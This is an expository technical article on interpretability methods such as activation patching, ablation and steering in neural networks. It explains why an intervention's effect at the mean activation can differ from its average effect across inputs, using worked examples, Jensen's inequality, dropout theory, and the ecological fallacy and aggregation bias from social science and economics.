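# The effect on an average input and the average effect across inputs in neural network attribution and steering

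## The two quantities and where averages enter the calculation

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by studying the calculations inside it. Its basic experiment is to change one internal quantity, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure how much the output changes. Researchers use this experiment for attribution (finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) and for steering (pushing the behaviour in a chosen direction). One input is rarely enough to support a conclusion, so they average over many. They can run the experiment on every input and average the changes in output, or they can average the internal quantities first and run the experiment once. These two procedures can give very different numbers because a real network's output is not a straight-line function of its internal quantities. If it were, the numbers would be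 the same.

### Networks, activations and output scores

Each layer of a neural network receives a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. An activation is the vector a layer computes for a given input.

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate running activation, the residual stream, for each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the token's own vector and everything that earlier layers have added. These additions come from attention heads, which carry information between token positions,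 and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately.

After the last layer, multiplication by a fixed "unembedding" matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. For an experiment, researchers need to reduce these outputs to a single number. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts the name that ends a sentence. For example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands a drink to somebody, and the model has to supply "Mary". The paper's main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences.

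In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference more than other scores, partly because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces an activation, or adds a vector to it, while the rest of the network runs as usual. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation (say, the output of one MLP) with the saved Louvre value, and lets the later layers recompute. If the logit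 for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each component of interest.

Ablation removes a component's information. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another input chosen at random. Wang and colleagues preferred the mean because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation, often the difference between the mean activation on prompts that show a behaviour and the mean on prompts that do not.

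### The average effect and the effect at the mean

Write F(x, a) for the output score when the network runs in context x with the activation under study set to a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use almost the same notation. Left alone, the network computes its own activation a(x), and the score is F(x, a(x)). Suppose the intervention adds a vector v. With E for the mean over inputs,

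average effect = E[ F(x, a(x) + v) − F(x, a(x)) ].

Now let ā = E[a(x)] be the averaged activation and x₀ some fixed context in which to run it. Then

effect at the mean = F(x₀, ā + v) − F(x₀, ā).

The gap is the average effect minus the effect at the mean. If an intervention sets the activation to a new value instead of adding v to it, that value replaces a(x) + v in the upper formula, and the mean of the new values replaces ā + v in the lower one.

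The lower formula is attractive because it takes far fewer model runs. For one component and a thousand inputs, the average effect takes two thousand runs, one with and one without the intervention on each input, while the effect at the mean takes two. This difference matters even more when there are many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one takes a separate run, so averaging over a thousand prompts would take 2.7 trillion runs.

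Attribution patching is a different shortcut that reduces the computation per component. It multiplies the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes) by the change in activation that a patch would make. For a pair of prompts, two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together, give an estimate for every component. Because the estimate is linear, it misses the curvature of the network's response to a full-sized patch, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out. This error arises on a single input, before any averaging.

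### What a run on a mean activation requires

Averaging over inputs makes sense only across token positions that play the same role. The fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next, and the mean of the two describes neither. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged only over sentences from the same template. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that positions align fully only when one template generated the whole dataset. In other datasets, researchers have to settle for matching a few roles, such as the five that Wang and colleagues picked by hand. For texts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues label spans of tokens by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another count as the same position. A simpler option is to average at the last token only. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation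 Steering* (2026) does this in its steering experiments, although it applies the resulting vector at every position.

The researcher also has to decide how to handle the rest of the context. Later attention heads use the other token positions, and if the intervention is on one head or one MLP, the residual stream around it still carries other information from the input. One option is to average the residual stream at every position of a layer, so the later layers no longer depend on any particular input. Another is to insert ā into a fixed, neutral prompt. A third is to keep each input's own context and insert ā into all of them, which gives E[ F(x, ā + v) − F(x, ā) ]. This saves no runs, but it separates the effect of averaging the activation from the effect of changing the context. These choices can give different numbers, so a reported effect at the mean is ambiguous unless the context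 is also specified.

Even with perfect alignment, ā may be a vector that the network never produces for any input. Kramár and colleagues take every replacement value from a real prompt, and they note that this excludes zero and mean ablation, which use values the network never computes.

### A worked example

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. If a is the logit difference between Mary and John, the function gives Mary's share of the two names' combined probability. This share is the output score. Half of the inputs have an activation of −4, the other half have +4, and the intervention adds 1 to each activation.

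| Starting activation | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| +4 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 |
| 0 (the mean) | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |

The average effect is the mean of 0.029 and 0.011, or about 0.020. The effect at the mean is about 0.231, more than eleven times as large, so the gap is about −0.211. The real inputs are all on the flat ends of the curve, where a push of 1 has little effect, but their mean is on the steep middle, where there are no inputs. If the researcher had scored the logit difference instead of the probability share, every row would show a change of exactly 1 and the gap would be zero, even with the same network and intervention.

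### Which steps are harmless

Averaging does no damage as long as the calculation only adds, subtracts or multiplies by fixed numbers. For two activations a(x) and b(x), the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

E[ b(x) − a(x) ] = E[ b(x) ] − E[ a(x) ].

For any fixed matrix W, E[ W a(x) ] = W E[ a(x) ]. A steering vector computed as the difference between two means therefore exactly equals the average difference between the two sets of activations. Averaging before or after adding to the residual stream also gives the same result, as does averaging before or after multiplying by the unembedding matrix.

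The two quantities can start to differ at the next nonlinear step. In a transformer, this step may be an MLP's nonlinear function, the softmax that sets the attention weights, or layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to its own spread. Barez and colleagues treat layer normalisation as roughly linear, but only for a fixed input, because the scaling factor changes from one input to the next. A product of two quantities is also nonlinear if both vary across inputs. Researchers also apply nonlinear operations to their scores after the network has finished, such as taking absolute values, ranking and applying cut-offs.

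### Four places where an average can enter

In a fully averaged run, the researcher intervenes on a state that is itself a mean. Such runs are rare, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) comes close. It compared language models before and after finetuning (further training on a narrow subject). The researchers subtracted one model's activations from the other's at each of the first five token positions and averaged the differences over 10,000 samples of text. They passed the averaged vector straight through the model's final normalisation and unembedding to see which words scored highest, and they also inserted it into prompts with no relevant content. In both tests the nonlinear steps acted on a mean. For steering, they added the vector to the ordinary activations of 20 chat prompts, so the starting states were not averages.

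Far more often, only the replacement or the added vector is a mean. Mean ablation and difference-of-means steering both work this way, and so do function vectors, which steer a model towards a task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built theirs by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over 45 prompts that demonstrate the task. They added the result to new prompts, each with its own context, and measured the outcome prompt by prompt. Ablation shows what a partial average of this kind changes. With x′ for a second, independent input, the two usual methods measure

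mean ablation: E[ F(x, ā) − F(x, a(x)) ]

resample ablation: E[ F(x, a(x′)) − F(x, a(x)) ].

Both quantities average the output over real contexts. The only difference is that one averages the replacement values before running the network, while the other runs the network with each value and averages the outputs. Any nonlinearity between the replaced value and the output makes their results differ.

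An average can also enter through a product. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient g by a change in activation δ, and the usual practice is to multiply on each input and average afterwards. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states the formula for one pair of prompts at a time, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) defines its target as the mean of the product over contexts. Averaging the two factors separately would lose their covariance, since for single numbers

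E[gδ] = E[g] E[δ] + Cov(g, δ).

If one input has a gradient and a change of +1 each, and another has −1 each, both products are 1, so their mean is 1, but the product of the separate means is 0. The Jacobian lens, a tool for reading off the words that an activation disposes a model to say, averages only one of the two factors it multiplies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes averaging the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives from an intermediate layer to the last one) over token positions and a thousand prompts, then multiplying it by the activation from one particular prompt. The researchers averaged the Jacobian to isolate the model's general disposition to voice a concept, not to save computation, because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes that disposition with the use of the concept in that prompt.

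Finally, signed scores may be averaged before an absolute value, a ranking or a cut-off.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect. For their gradient estimates, they take the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, so that positive and negative estimates cannot cancel. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, also average absolute scores, then keep the connections between components that rank highest. If a component has effects of +1 and −1 on two inputs, the absolute value of the mean is 0 and the mean of the absolute values is 1. The first measures the net effect and the second measures the average size of the effects, so a ranking can depend heavily on which is used.

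The same cancellation occurs within one input when researchers add up scores over token positions. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small twice, once taking absolute values before summing over positions and once after. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% when only the data sample changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which covers five models, cancellation across positions removed 7–13% of the total absolute attribution.

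### Two separate errors

Someone can make an error about the whole set of inputs by reporting the effect at the mean as the average effect, or an error about a particular input by reporting the average effect as if it held for that input. Either error can occur without the other.

If the push in the logistic example is very small instead of 1, every input responds alike, because the slope of the curve is about 0.018 at both −4 and +4. The average effect then describes each input correctly, but the effect at the mean is fourteen times too large, because the slope there is 0.25. The reverse can happen when the score is linear in the activation, with a slope of +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. Adding 1 then has an average effect of zero, and so does putting the mean activation into every context and adding 1 there. The two quantities agree, although the intervention moves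 the score by one point on every input.

Intervening on each input takes more runs, but averaging the results measures the average effect directly and so removes the error about the whole set. Removing the error about a particular input also requires keeping the individual results. Research on circuits, the sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour, is divided between these two aims. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the components behind a capability, and judges them by performance on a whole dataset, from work that traces how a model reached its decision on one query. A circuit that recovers a model's average performance on a thousand sentences may still be the wrong explanation of how the model handles another sentence.

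## What the mathematics says about the size of the gap

The size of the gap depends on how widely the activations spread around their mean and on how the score curves over that range. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the gap in simple cases. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, gives the gap's rough size. Both are easiest to follow when every input has the same context, so that the score F(a) depends only on the activation.

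### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For example, a² is convex. Jensen's inequality states that, for any convex F,

E[F(a)] ≥ F(E[a]).

For a concave function, which bends the other way, the inequality reverses. Take the convex function F(a) = a² as an example. If a is 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, the mean of a² is 5, but the square of the mean is 4. Mathematicians call the difference E[F(a)] − F(ā) the Jensen gap.

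A Jensen gap belongs to one state of the network, whereas an effect compares two states. Rearranging the definitions of the two effects gives

gap = ( E[F(a + v)] − F(ā + v) ) − ( E[F(a)] − F(ā) ),

which is the Jensen gap after the intervention minus the Jensen gap before it. If F is convex, neither bracket is negative, but their difference can have either sign. Knowing that a score is convex therefore does not tell a researcher whether the effect at the mean is too high or too low.

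### Replacing an activation and adding to one

In one dimension, the second-order expansion of F around the mean is

F(a) ≈ F(ā) + F′(ā)(a − ā) + ½ F″(ā)(a − ā)².

Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the middle term drops out when we average over inputs. The mean squared deviation is the variance, which leaves

E[F(a)] − F(ā) ≈ ½ F″(ā) Var(a).

*A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) gives the expansion in this form for a single artificial neuron. When the activation has many coordinates, the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces F″, the covariance matrix Σ replaces the variance, and the right-hand side becomes ½ tr(HΣ), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To get this trace, we can multiply the variance along each main direction of the spread by the curvature of the score in that direction, then add the results. A direction in which the activations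 vary but the score has no curvature contributes nothing, and directions with opposite curvature can cancel.

This formula applies directly to the difference between resample and mean ablation, because both subtract the same unmodified run, which cancels out. The resample result minus the mean result is about ½ tr(HΣ), where H is evaluated at ā and averaged over contexts. The replacement must be independent of the input it goes into, so that the same Σ applies in every context. Li and Janson define a "total" ablation by this independence.

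Adding a vector is different, because the cloud of activations moves without changing shape. The variance is the same before and after, so most of the second-order terms cancel. In one dimension, for a small push d,

gap ≈ ½ [F″(ā + d) − F″(ā)] Var(a) ≈ ½ F‴(ā) d Var(a).

The gap for steering depends on how fast the curvature changes, so a strongly curved score can have no gap. The function F = a² is an example. Adding d changes the score by 2ad + d² on each input. The mean of this is 2ād + d², which is also the change at the mean, so the gap is zero however widely the activations spread. Setting the activation to 0 instead changes the score by −a². The average effect is −(ā² + Var(a)), the effect at the mean is −ā², and the gap is −Var(a). Using the effect at the mean in place of the average effect can therefore be exact for steering but wrong for ablation at the same place in the same network.

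### The covariance term

In attribution patching, averaging the gradient g and the change in activation δ separately loses their covariance. To derive this term, write each as its mean plus a deviation, g = E[g] + g̃ and δ = E[δ] + δ̃. Their product has four terms. The two that combine a mean with a deviation average to zero, which leaves

E[gδ] = E[g] E[δ] + E[g̃δ̃] = E[g] E[δ] + Cov(g, δ).

For vectors, the covariance term is a sum over coordinates.

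A steering vector is the same on every input, so δ does not vary and its covariance with the gradient is zero. Averaging the gradients first therefore does not change the result. For removal, the change is −a(x), and the gradient usually depends on a(x) too, so the two can covary. For example, if F = a², the gradient is 2a and the change is −a, so their covariance is −2 Var(a).

An average of gradients is also not the gradient at the average. E[F′(a)] differs from F′(ā) by about ½ F‴(ā) Var(a), which is the additive gap again, per unit of push. (If the activations have a Gaussian distribution, an exact identity gives the average derivative as a covariance, without any expansion.)

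Another covariance appears when the context varies along with the activation. Suppose the score is c(x)a², where the coefficient c depends on the rest of the input. Inserting ā into every context and adding d then gives a gap of 2d Cov(c(x), a(x)), whereas the gap was zero when c was fixed. The cancellation that made the steering gap zero fails if the score curves more in contexts where the activation is large.

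### When there is no gap

The gap is zero for any set of inputs if everything downstream of the activation is linear, with the same slope in every context. If it is still linear but the slope depends on the context, inserting the mean activation ā into each context gives the correct average effect of adding a vector, but a run in one fixed context reflects only that context's slope. When measuring the effect of removing the activation, even inserting ā into each context misses the covariance between the slope and the activation.

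A network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, is piecewise linear. Each pattern of active and inactive units defines a region of possible activations, and within a region the output is a linear function plus a constant. There is no gap if all the inputs and their mean stay in one such region before and after the change. The regions are convex, so the mean is in a region whenever all the inputs are. The condition is still hard to meet, because a single input across a boundary breaks it.

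Even when activations are distributed symmetrically, the mean score can differ from the score at the mean activation. Symmetry removes the third-order term from the expansion of E[F(a)], because the positive and negative cubes cancel, but the variance term remains because squares are never negative. In the logistic example, the activations of −4 and +4 were symmetric around zero. Before the push, the mean score and the score at the mean were both 0.5, but only because the logistic curve has a matching symmetry around zero. The push moved the activations to −3 and +5, which are symmetric around 1, where the curve has no such symmetry. The mean score was then 0.520, while the score at the mean was 0.731.

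### A change of sign

Three ReLUs are enough to give the average effect and the effect at the mean opposite signs. The function

F(a) = ReLU(a + 1) − 2 ReLU(a) + ReLU(a − 1)

has the shape of a tent. It is zero up to a = −1, rises with a slope of +1 to a peak at 0, falls with a slope of −1 until a = 1, and is zero from there on. Take three inputs with activations of 0.2, 0.2 and −1.9. Their mean is −0.5, which is on the rising side, where the slope is +1. The slopes at the inputs themselves are −1, −1 and 0, and their average is −2/3.

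Adding 0.1 to the activation therefore raises the score by 0.1 at the mean but lowers it by about 0.067 on average. The ratio between the two effects is the same for any increase up to 0.5. A researcher who tested the intervention only at the mean would conclude that it promotes the behaviour, when it suppresses the behaviour on two inputs and does nothing on the third. The average effect is correct for the whole set but does not match the effect on any single input.

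### The parts of a network that produce a gap

A ReLU produces a Jensen gap only when its inputs fall on both sides of its threshold. *The Dropout Learning Algorithm* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2014) analyses the case of a normally distributed input. If the distribution is centred on the threshold, the gap is proportional to the standard deviation s. For a slope of 1, the mean output is about 0.4s, while the output at the mean input is zero. If the centre is two standard deviations from the threshold, the gap drops below 0.01s. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers, curves upwards near zero and slightly downwards beyond about ±1.4, so Jensen's inequality does not determine the sign of the gap.

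The gap can be large for a whole MLP. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compares each MLP's output on a token's mean activation with its average output over the token's occurrences, for the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a large body of text. With the average over all tokens subtracted, the cosine between the two results (1 means the same direction) was 0.77 in GPT-2 small and 0.86 in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers. In the middle layers of GPT-2 it fell to 0.65, and the error was larger than the quantity being estimated. The error reduced the cosine for the residual stream by only 0.02–0.03 per layer, partly because the MLP's output is just one term in the sum. These measurements come from ordinary runs, whereas the error in estimating the effect of an added vector would depend only on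 how much the vector changes the Jensen gap.

In an attention head, softmax produces a gap because it saturates. With two tokens, it is a logistic function of the difference between their attention scores, so it is flat when one score is much higher and steep when the scores are equal. Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one token on half of the inputs and to the other token on the rest, so that the averaged scores are equal. A small change in a score then shifts a lot of attention in the averaged run but hardly any on a real input.

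Attention also multiplies activations together. A score is the product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another, and the head's output is the attention weight times a value vector. Each product adds a covariance. Adler and colleagues found that ignoring the covariance between attention weights and values lowered the cosine similarity by at most about 0.005 per layer when they predicted a token's average activation in GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3-14B.

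Average attention was a poor substitute on individual texts. The researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads at the positions of frequent tokens with predictions from average attention patterns and average values. Early in training, this barely changed how well the models predicted text. After 100 billion tokens of training, it raised the prediction loss of Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-12B and OLMo-2-7B by 2.5 to 2.8 nats, roughly doubling it. The replacement removes the context-specific content of the values as well as the covariance, so the missing covariance does not explain the whole increase. Still, the contrast shows that an average can be nearly right for a whole body of text and badly wrong for a particular sentence.

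Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that most steps of layer normalisation can merge into neighbouring linear layers, but the division by the standard deviation cannot. Researchers often treat the divisor as a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this on the direct effects of GPT-2 small's attention heads on the logit of the correct next token. Keeping the old divisor after removing a head's output gave an average error of 49% of the size of the effect, with a confidence interval of 30–66%. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had finetuned to work without normalisation. This error arises on single inputs, before effects are averaged across inputs. It also cannot be the main problem with attribution patching, which was no more accurate on the models without normalisation.

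Averaging makes normalisation more troublesome, because the mean of several vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves unless they all point the same way. For n vectors of length r, with a cosine of c between every pair,

|ā|² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·aⱼ = r² [ 1/n + (1 − 1/n) c ].

As n grows, the length of the mean approaches r√c, so when the cosine c is 0.25, the mean approaches half the length of each vector. Each vector then has a shared part of length 0.5r and an individual part of length about 0.87r at right angles to it. Averaging many vectors cancels the individual parts and leaves only the shared part.

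A steering vector that is one tenth as long as an ordinary activation is one fifth as long as the mean. When the vector is added to each, normalisation brings both sums to the same length, so the vector has roughly twice as much relative weight in the averaged run. Rescaling the mean to the usual length would correct the proportion, but it would not restore the individual parts.

The amount of shrinkage depends on which activations are averaged. For occurrences of the same token, Adler and colleagues compared the normalisation layer's output at the mean input with its mean output. The two had almost exactly the same direction but differed by 10–28% in length. By the formula above, this corresponds to cosines of about 0.5 to 0.8 between the normalised activations. Averaging over different tokens shrinks the mean further. In the early and middle layers of GPT-2, the distance between a typical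 token's mean and the overall mean was about 0.8 times the length of the overall mean. The shrinkage would probably be greater without a few very large coordinates, which averaging barely changes because they have nearly the same value for every token.

These sources also interact as a change travels through the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature of the whole downstream path was 2–66 times that of the patched neuron's nonlinearity, so inspecting the neuron alone is a poor way to estimate the gap.

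### Dropout as an early case

Dropout trains a neural network by deleting units at random, often half of them, each time the network processes an example. A network with n units that can be deleted has 2ⁿ possible subnetworks, all sharing the same weights. Ideally the final prediction would average the predictions of all these subnetworks, but there are too many to run. Practitioners instead run the full network once, with each weight multiplied by the probability that its unit survives. This single run approximates the subnetworks' average prediction on the same input.

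Baldi and Sadowski, in *Understanding Dropout* (2013), worked out what this single run computes. In a linear network it is exactly the average. For a single logistic unit, it is exactly a different kind of average. Let Oᵢ be the unit's output in subnetwork i, which has probability Pᵢ and gives the unit a total input of Sᵢ. Let G be the weighted geometric mean of the outputs (the product of all the Oᵢ, each raised to the power Pᵢ), and let G′ be the same for 1 − Oᵢ. Since the logistic function σ satisfies (1 − σ(S))/σ(S) = e^(−S), the ratio G′/G is e^(−E[S]), and therefore

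G / (G + G′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−E[S])) = σ(E[S]).

The right-hand side is the output of the averaged run, so its error is the distance between the ordinary mean of the outputs and this normalised geometric mean. With m for the mean output and V for the variance of the outputs across subnetworks, a second-order expansion gives

m − G/(G + G′) ≈ V(1 − 2m)/(1 − 2V).

Because V cannot exceed m(1 − m), the size of the right-hand side is at most 2m(1 − m)|1 − 2m|. This bound is zero when m is 0, 0.5 or 1, and is never more than about 0.19.

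Baldi and Sadowski's bound limits the second-order estimate of the error, not the error itself, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the error is always small. In the logistic example, with activations of −3 and +5, the mean output is 0.520 and the output at the mean activation is 0.731. The error is therefore 0.211, about ten times the bound of 0.020. In their longer 2014 paper, Baldi and Sadowski acknowledge that the approximation can fail at the extremes, for instance when one subnetwork outputs 1 and nearly all the others output values close to 0.

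For deeper networks, the dropout analysis applies the approximation one layer at a time. At each layer, it also requires the mean of a unit's survival (1 if kept, 0 if dropped) times its activity to equal the product of their means. Dropout guarantees this because it deletes units at random, independently of their activity, so the covariance is zero. Nothing guarantees that gradients and activation changes on real inputs have zero covariance.

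To test the approximation, Baldi and Sadowski trained a classifier of handwritten digits with four hidden layers of 1,200 units each. For a fixed input, they sampled 10,000 random subnetworks and compared each unit's average activity with its activity in the single run. The difference grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units. They argue in the 2014 paper that the growth is slow because the errors of different units behave like small independent noise and partly cancel.

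*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) used networks small enough to run all 2²⁰ subnetworks, about a million, instead of sampling them. It compared the test error of the geometric mean of their predictions with that of the arithmetic mean. Across seven tasks, the two test errors never differed by more than 0.75% in absolute terms, and the relative difference rarely exceeded 20% except on one synthetic task. These results suggest that the two means classify about equally well, but they can pick the same class while giving it quite different probabilities. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) still described the quality of the one-run approximation as largely unknown. It called the error the "inference gap" and aimed to control it explicitly.

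The good results may not carry over to interpretability, because dropout training makes the shortcut more accurate. Baldi and Sadowski show that it tends to reduce the variance across subnetworks that causes the error. Ordinary training does not comparably encourage a language model's response to a mean activation to match its average response to real ones. Li and Janson similarly argue that a network trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as missing information, which makes zero ablation a more accurate test of what a component contributes. But retraining with dropout changes the model the researcher wanted to study and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components.

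### What local expansions miss

The expansions use derivatives at the mean, so they can fail completely when the inputs are far from it. In the tent example, the second and third derivatives at −0.5 are zero, so the formula for adding a vector predicts no gap. The true gap is large enough to reverse the sign of the effect. It is caused by the thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, which don't affect the derivatives at −0.5.

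Even for a smooth function, the difference in curvature can predict the gap poorly when activations are widely spread. If the activations in the logistic example were −0.5 and +0.5, it would predict a gap of −0.0114 for a push of 1, close to the true −0.0110. For activations of −4 and +4, it predicts −0.73, while the true gap is −0.21. The predicted average effect is then about −0.50, which is impossible because the logistic function always rises. Adding higher terms makes the estimate at ±4 worse, because the Taylor series of the logistic function around zero converges only for activations between −π and +π.

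If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error of the second-order expansion at distance |δ| is at most L|δ|³/6. Zhang and Wang use this bound for single patches. Averaging it over inputs gives L/6 times the mean cubed distance from ā. Doubling the spread therefore multiplies the second-order term by four and the error bound by eight. At a ReLU threshold the second derivative does not exist, so the bound does not apply.

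Adler and colleagues traced a failure of this kind in Llama-3.2-3B. They started from each frequent token's embedding, used average attention patterns to carry it from layer to layer, and applied each MLP once to the resulting average. In one early MLP, the accumulated error grew 17-fold. A test with small errors would have shown little of this growth, since a scaled-down error in the same direction grew only 1.6-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for one in a random direction. The full-sized error was 36% as long as the average activation, enough to push some of the MLP's gates (units whose output multiplies that of other units) across their thresholds. About 25 of the 8,192 gates accounted for 95% of the excess growth, while 25 random gates accounted for 0.1%. They found no comparable jump at any layer of the four other models they tested, and could not explain why this model's gates lie so close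 to their thresholds.

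## Evidence from grouped data: the ecological fallacy and aggregation bias

Social scientists studied the problem of averages long before large neural networks existed. Governments often publish averages for areas but keep individual records private, so researchers had to work out what they could infer about individuals from a relation among averages. Some errors in these inferences come from nonlinearity, as in a neural network, but others arise even when every relation is linear.

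### Robinson's census study

The best-known demonstration is W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), in which Robinson calculated both individual and ecological correlations from 1930 US census data on about 97 million people aged ten or over. An individual correlation relates two properties of a person, such as being illiterate and being born abroad, while an ecological correlation relates two properties of a group, such as a state's percentages of illiterate people and immigrants.

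| Correlation of illiteracy with | Nine census divisions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The ecological correlation for race has the right sign but is far too large, and the one for foreign birth has the wrong sign. About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, yet the areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. They corrected the state-level correlation for foreign birth from −0.53 to −0.46, which still has the wrong sign.

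The two kinds of correlation can differ so much because area percentages depend only on totals. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. These totals allow any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000.

The reversal becomes clear if we split the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. With g for the group and a bar for a group's mean,

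Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X̄_g, Ȳ_g) + E[ Cov(X, Y within g) ].

An ecological correlation reflects only the first term. Suppose two regions have equal populations. In the first, 30% of residents are immigrants, and illiteracy is 1% among natives and 6% among immigrants. In the second, 2% are immigrants, and the rates are 8% and 13%. Immigrants are 5 points more likely to be illiterate in both regions, so the within-group covariance is positive, at 0.0057. But overall illiteracy is 2.5% in the first region and 8.1% in the second, so the between-group covariance is −0.0039. The total covariance is still positive, at 0.0018, even though the region with more immigrants has less illiteracy. A similar pattern occurred in 1930, when immigrants tended to settle where natives were more literate.

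Robinson wrote the same identity in terms of correlations. If η² is the share of a variable's variance that lies between areas, r the individual correlation, r_e the ecological one and r_w the average correlation within areas, then

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w.

He argued that ecological correlations are normally larger than individual ones, because a correlation is rarely stronger inside relatively homogeneous areas than in the whole population. But it is stronger inside areas in his own second example, where r = 0.118 and r_e is negative, so the formula requires r_w to be greater than 0.118. His main conclusion, that an ecological correlation cannot substitute for an individual one, does not depend on this generalisation.

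Hubert and Wainer, quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace the point back to a 1939 article by Thorndike and credit Selvin with the label "ecological fallacy" in 1958. The correlation between group means need not be related to the correlation between individuals. An invented data set in *Bats, bugs, and babies* has a correlation of 0.998 between group means and −0.07 between individuals.

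### When the group is the subject

Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, questioned Robinson's assumption that researchers always want to know about individuals. They accepted his calculations, according to Harvard Medical School, but reanalysed the 1930 census with a model that estimates individual and state effects together. The states' racial and immigrant make-up did not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. Allowing for state effects also considerably weakened the individual associations. Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools by race, had a strong effect on illiteracy, especially among Black residents.

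A segregation law is a property of a state, so a study that records only individual characteristics will miss it. Subramanian and colleagues call this mistake the individualistic fallacy, the opposite of the ecological fallacy. Someone choosing between state policies may also want to know the state-level relation itself.

Group data can give a better estimate of an individual relation than individual data. Wakefield (2001), in *A Critique of Ecological Studies*, considers a disease risk that rises linearly with both an exposure and an unmeasured second factor. If the two are correlated within each area, an estimate of the exposure's effect from individuals in one area will include some of the second factor's effect. But if their area averages are uncorrelated, a comparison between areas gives the correct slope for the exposure.

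### Aggregation bias in economics

Economists have the same problem when they estimate how people behave from national totals. Henri Theil showed in *Linear Aggregation of Economic Relations* (1954) that aggregation bias does not require any curvature. Suppose household i spends a fraction βᵢ of each extra dollar it receives, and gets a share bᵢ of each extra dollar of national income. The shares add up to 1. For N households with a mean fraction of β̄, an extra dollar of national income raises total spending by

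Σ βᵢbᵢ = β̄ + N Cov(β, b).

If two households spend 90 and 50 cents of each extra dollar and share new income equally, the aggregate slope is 0.70, the average of their individual slopes. If all new income goes to the second household, the aggregate slope is 0.50, although neither household has changed its behaviour. The difference comes from the covariance between a household's spending rate and its share of new income, which is the same kind of term as the covariance in attribution patching.

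In 1953, William Gorman showed that total demand depends only on total income, not on how it is distributed, if each household's spending on each good, at given prices, is a straight-line function of its income with the same slope for all households, though the intercepts may differ. Moving a dollar from one household to another then lowers one household's spending on each good by as much as it raises the other's. If a network meets the same condition, the effect on the average input equals the average effect across inputs.

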